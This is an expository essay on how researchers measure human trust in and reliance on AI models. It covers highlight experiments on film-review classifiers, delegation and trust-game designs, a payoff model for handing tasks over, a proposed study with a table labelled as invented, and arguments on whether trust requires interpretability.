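When people make the same mistakes as a model, the model didn't necessarily cause all of them. Workers in the 2019 experiment made an estimated 34% of the classifier's mistakes even without seeing its predictions or any highlights.

Now suppose highlights make people follow only 90% of the right predictions. If they still follow 40% of the wrong ones, their accuracy falls to 84%, because they reject more right predictions without catching more mistakes. But if they follow only 10% of the wrong ones, their accuracy rises to 90%. People follow the model less in both cases, so a drop in reliance doesn't show whether the highlights did harm.

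In the 2019 experiment, COVAR highlights raised workers' agreement with the classifier, which seemed to be the opposite of the 2020 result. But the workers couldn't see the classifier's output and had only the highlights as information about it, so any influence from the highlights was likely to move their answers towards the classifier's.

Once people can see the prediction, highlights add no information about which class the model chose and can only make the prediction more or less convincing. Suppose the model correctly classifies a review as positive but highlights "film", "scene" and "one". A reader who was ready to accept the prediction may now doubt it, and a confidence score of 58% could have the same effect. This may partly explain why the results differ. Whatever the reason, an increase in people's agreement with a hidden output is a poor predictor of whether they will follow a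 visible one.

### Handing over the decision before seeing the answer

In a stricter test, described earlier, people choose whether to hand over a decision before seeing the model's answer. In 2016, David Miller and colleagues called their version the trust fall, after the exercise in which someone falls backwards and relies on others to catch them.

Tim Miller, the critic of the trust ratio, describes two ways to use this test for comparing explanations. In the first, which Huber and colleagues used in 2021, each participant gets to know two AI agents of different quality, with explanations, and then picks one for each new task. If the explanations are good, people should pick the better agent more often. In the second, each participant sees a single agent and chooses whether to use it or do the task themselves.

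When people choose between two agents, their confidence in their own ability doesn't matter, but even those who trust neither agent have to pick one. Letting people choose between an agent and themselves allows them to reject the agent, but the result then depends on how good they think they are at the task. Hussein and colleagues combined features of both designs in a 2020 experiment on robot swarms. They also gave people a trust questionnaire at intervals to estimate how much of the effect of the agent's quality on reliance was mediated by stated trust.

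Economists measure trust with money, and some researchers now measure trust in AI the same way. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number $x$ to an AI. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the AI returned some number $y$, leaving the participant with $(100 - x) + y$. Someone who sends 50 points and gets 75 back ends with 125.

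Participants knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. An AI that did this perfectly would return nothing, so anyone who sent points must have expected it to be fairer than the instructions suggested, or have been willing to gamble. Players take a real risk, but the game measures whether they trust an AI to share points, which is little evidence of whether they would trust a classifier to be right.

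### Why stated trust and behaviour diverge

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who had little trust in AI but relied on it a lot, and who trusted human experts a lot but seldom relied on them. One called AI "terrible at math", but students still used it because nobody else was available at two in the morning. They also found AI socially easier to approach. Interviews can't establish how common this mismatch between trust and reliance is, but they show that it can be sensible.

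A simple calculation shows how effort, incentives and self-confidence affect behaviour. Suppose a correct answer earns a bonus $b$, and doing the task yourself takes effort worth $c$. Let $p_M$ be how likely you think the model is to be right, and $p_H$ how likely you think you are. If you care only about the expected payoff, you will hand the task over when

$$p_M b > p_H b - c, \quad \text{or} \quad p_M > p_H - \frac{c}{b}$$

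Suppose someone expects to be right 90% of the time and thinks the model is right 75% of the time. If the bonus is 5 cents and the effort is worth 1 cent, the threshold is $0.90 - 0.20 = 0.70$, so they hand the task over. If the bonus is 20 cents, the threshold is 0.85, so they do the task themselves, even though their opinion of the model is the same. Someone with the same opinion who expects to be right only 60% of the time would hand the task over for either bonus.

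Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people weigh effort and stakes in this way. People are less likely to over-rely on an AI when a mistake could mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are judging the sentiment of a tweet. A low-paid experiment with film reviews may therefore make people look more trusting than they would be at work.

Researchers draw different conclusions from this. Scharowski and colleagues regard trust as an attitude, so they think a study that records only behaviour doesn't measure it. Miller considers reliance the better measure of whether trust is well calibrated, partly because people's ratings often don't match what they do. But he also wants to know what people say, because an explanation that increased reliance but left users uneasy would hardly be a success. It makes sense to collect both ratings and reliance, along with people's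 estimates of their own accuracy, which help explain any gap between the two.

### A study that meets Miller's requirements

Miller sets four requirements for testing whether an explanation improves trust:

- **A measurable task.** Participants must do something whose outcome the experimenter can score.
- **Risk.** Misplaced trust or distrust must cost participants something, and they must know this.
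- **A choice to rely.** Participants must be able to use the model or not. Miller requires this only for measuring trust through behaviour.
- **Manipulated trustworthiness.** The experimenter must vary how good the model is. If an explanation raises trust in a single model of unknown quality, nobody can say whether that is an improvement.

A study of film reviews could meet all four:

1. Prepare two classifiers, one that is right on 90% of reviews and one that is right on 60%. Workers in the 2019 experiment were right 78% of the time without highlights, so people should generally hand reviews over to the first and keep them from the second. If both classifiers were better than people, handing everything over would be the right choice in either case.
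2. Assign each participant at random to one classifier and to one kind of explanation or none.
3. Let participants study 30 reviews with the classifier's outputs, the true labels and any explanations. Then ask them to rate their trust and distrust, and to estimate their own accuracy.
4. For 40 new reviews, hide the output and the explanation. Participants choose whether to label each review themselves or hand it over. They gain 10 cents for a right answer and lose 10 cents from a starting sum for a wrong one, whoever gave it.
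5. Have participants label ten more reviews with no option to hand them over, to measure how accurate they really are.

The result of interest is how much more often people rely on the better classifier than on the worse one. The following figures are invented:

| Condition | Handed over to the 90% classifier | Handed over to the 60% classifier | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
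| Explanation A | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| Explanation B | 65% | 35% | 30 points |

Explanation A makes people rely more on both the better and the worse classifier, while B helps them tell the two apart. An experimenter who tested only the better classifier would choose A. Jacovi and colleagues propose using the same logic to measure warranted trust, by measuring trust, changing the model's actual quality, and measuring trust again. The more trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it is warranted.

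Miller suggests making the second classifier worse by adding random noise to a good model's answers, which is easy. But random mistakes follow no pattern, so no explanation could help people work out which reviews to keep. Training the second classifier on too few examples, or on flawed ones, would produce mistakes more like those of real models.

Small bonuses create only small risks. Miller argues that these are enough to make participants vulnerable, but warns against applying the results to decisions where far more is at stake. Games can also give people something to lose. In one of his experiments, participants set up a leaderboard, and some asked to take part again without pay to improve their position. Researchers could also deceive participants about the risk, but this has obvious ethical problems.

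Miller thinks studies outside the laboratory can't properly measure how explanations affect trust unless researchers can manipulate how trustworthy the model is. This seems too strict, because companies sometimes release updates that make a model noticeably better or worse at certain tasks. Researchers could learn a lot by tracking reliance before and after such an update, although other things may change at the same time.

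### Whether trust requires interpretability

Researchers often justify work on interpretability by saying that people can't trust a model they don't understand. Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who check their pulse after getting a pacemaker gradually learn to trust the device.

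Shen regards AI as a tool without intentions, so trusting it means judging how it will behave. He defines a model's trustworthiness for a contract as the probability that it will fulfil the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour. Anyone who can run the model as often as they like on any data can collect that evidence without looking inside, so interpretability isn't necessary.

Shen argues that interpretability isn't sufficient by comparing models with software and medicines. Programmers can verify a short program by reading it, but they test a long one, and regulators want trials of a drug as well as a theory of why it should work. Another reason, according to Jacovi and colleagues, is that seeing how a model reasons makes a person trust it only if the reasoning matches what they already consider good reasoning. A layperson may follow every branch of a small medical decision tree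 and still not know whether the branches make sense.

The argument that interpretability isn't sufficient is convincing for complicated models, but the argument that it isn't necessary depends on having the right test data. Shen admits that testing can take enormous effort, and that interpretability can help when data are scarce or when people can't specify exactly what they want from the model.

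The pneumonia model that treated asthma as lowering the risk of death illustrates the difficulty. Reading the model's rules was enough to reveal the danger, but testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have made the asthma rule look correct, because their asthma patients had received intensive care. To discover the danger by testing, someone would have needed data on asthma patients who didn't receive that care, or would have had to think of varying asthma alone and then recognise the result as a problem.
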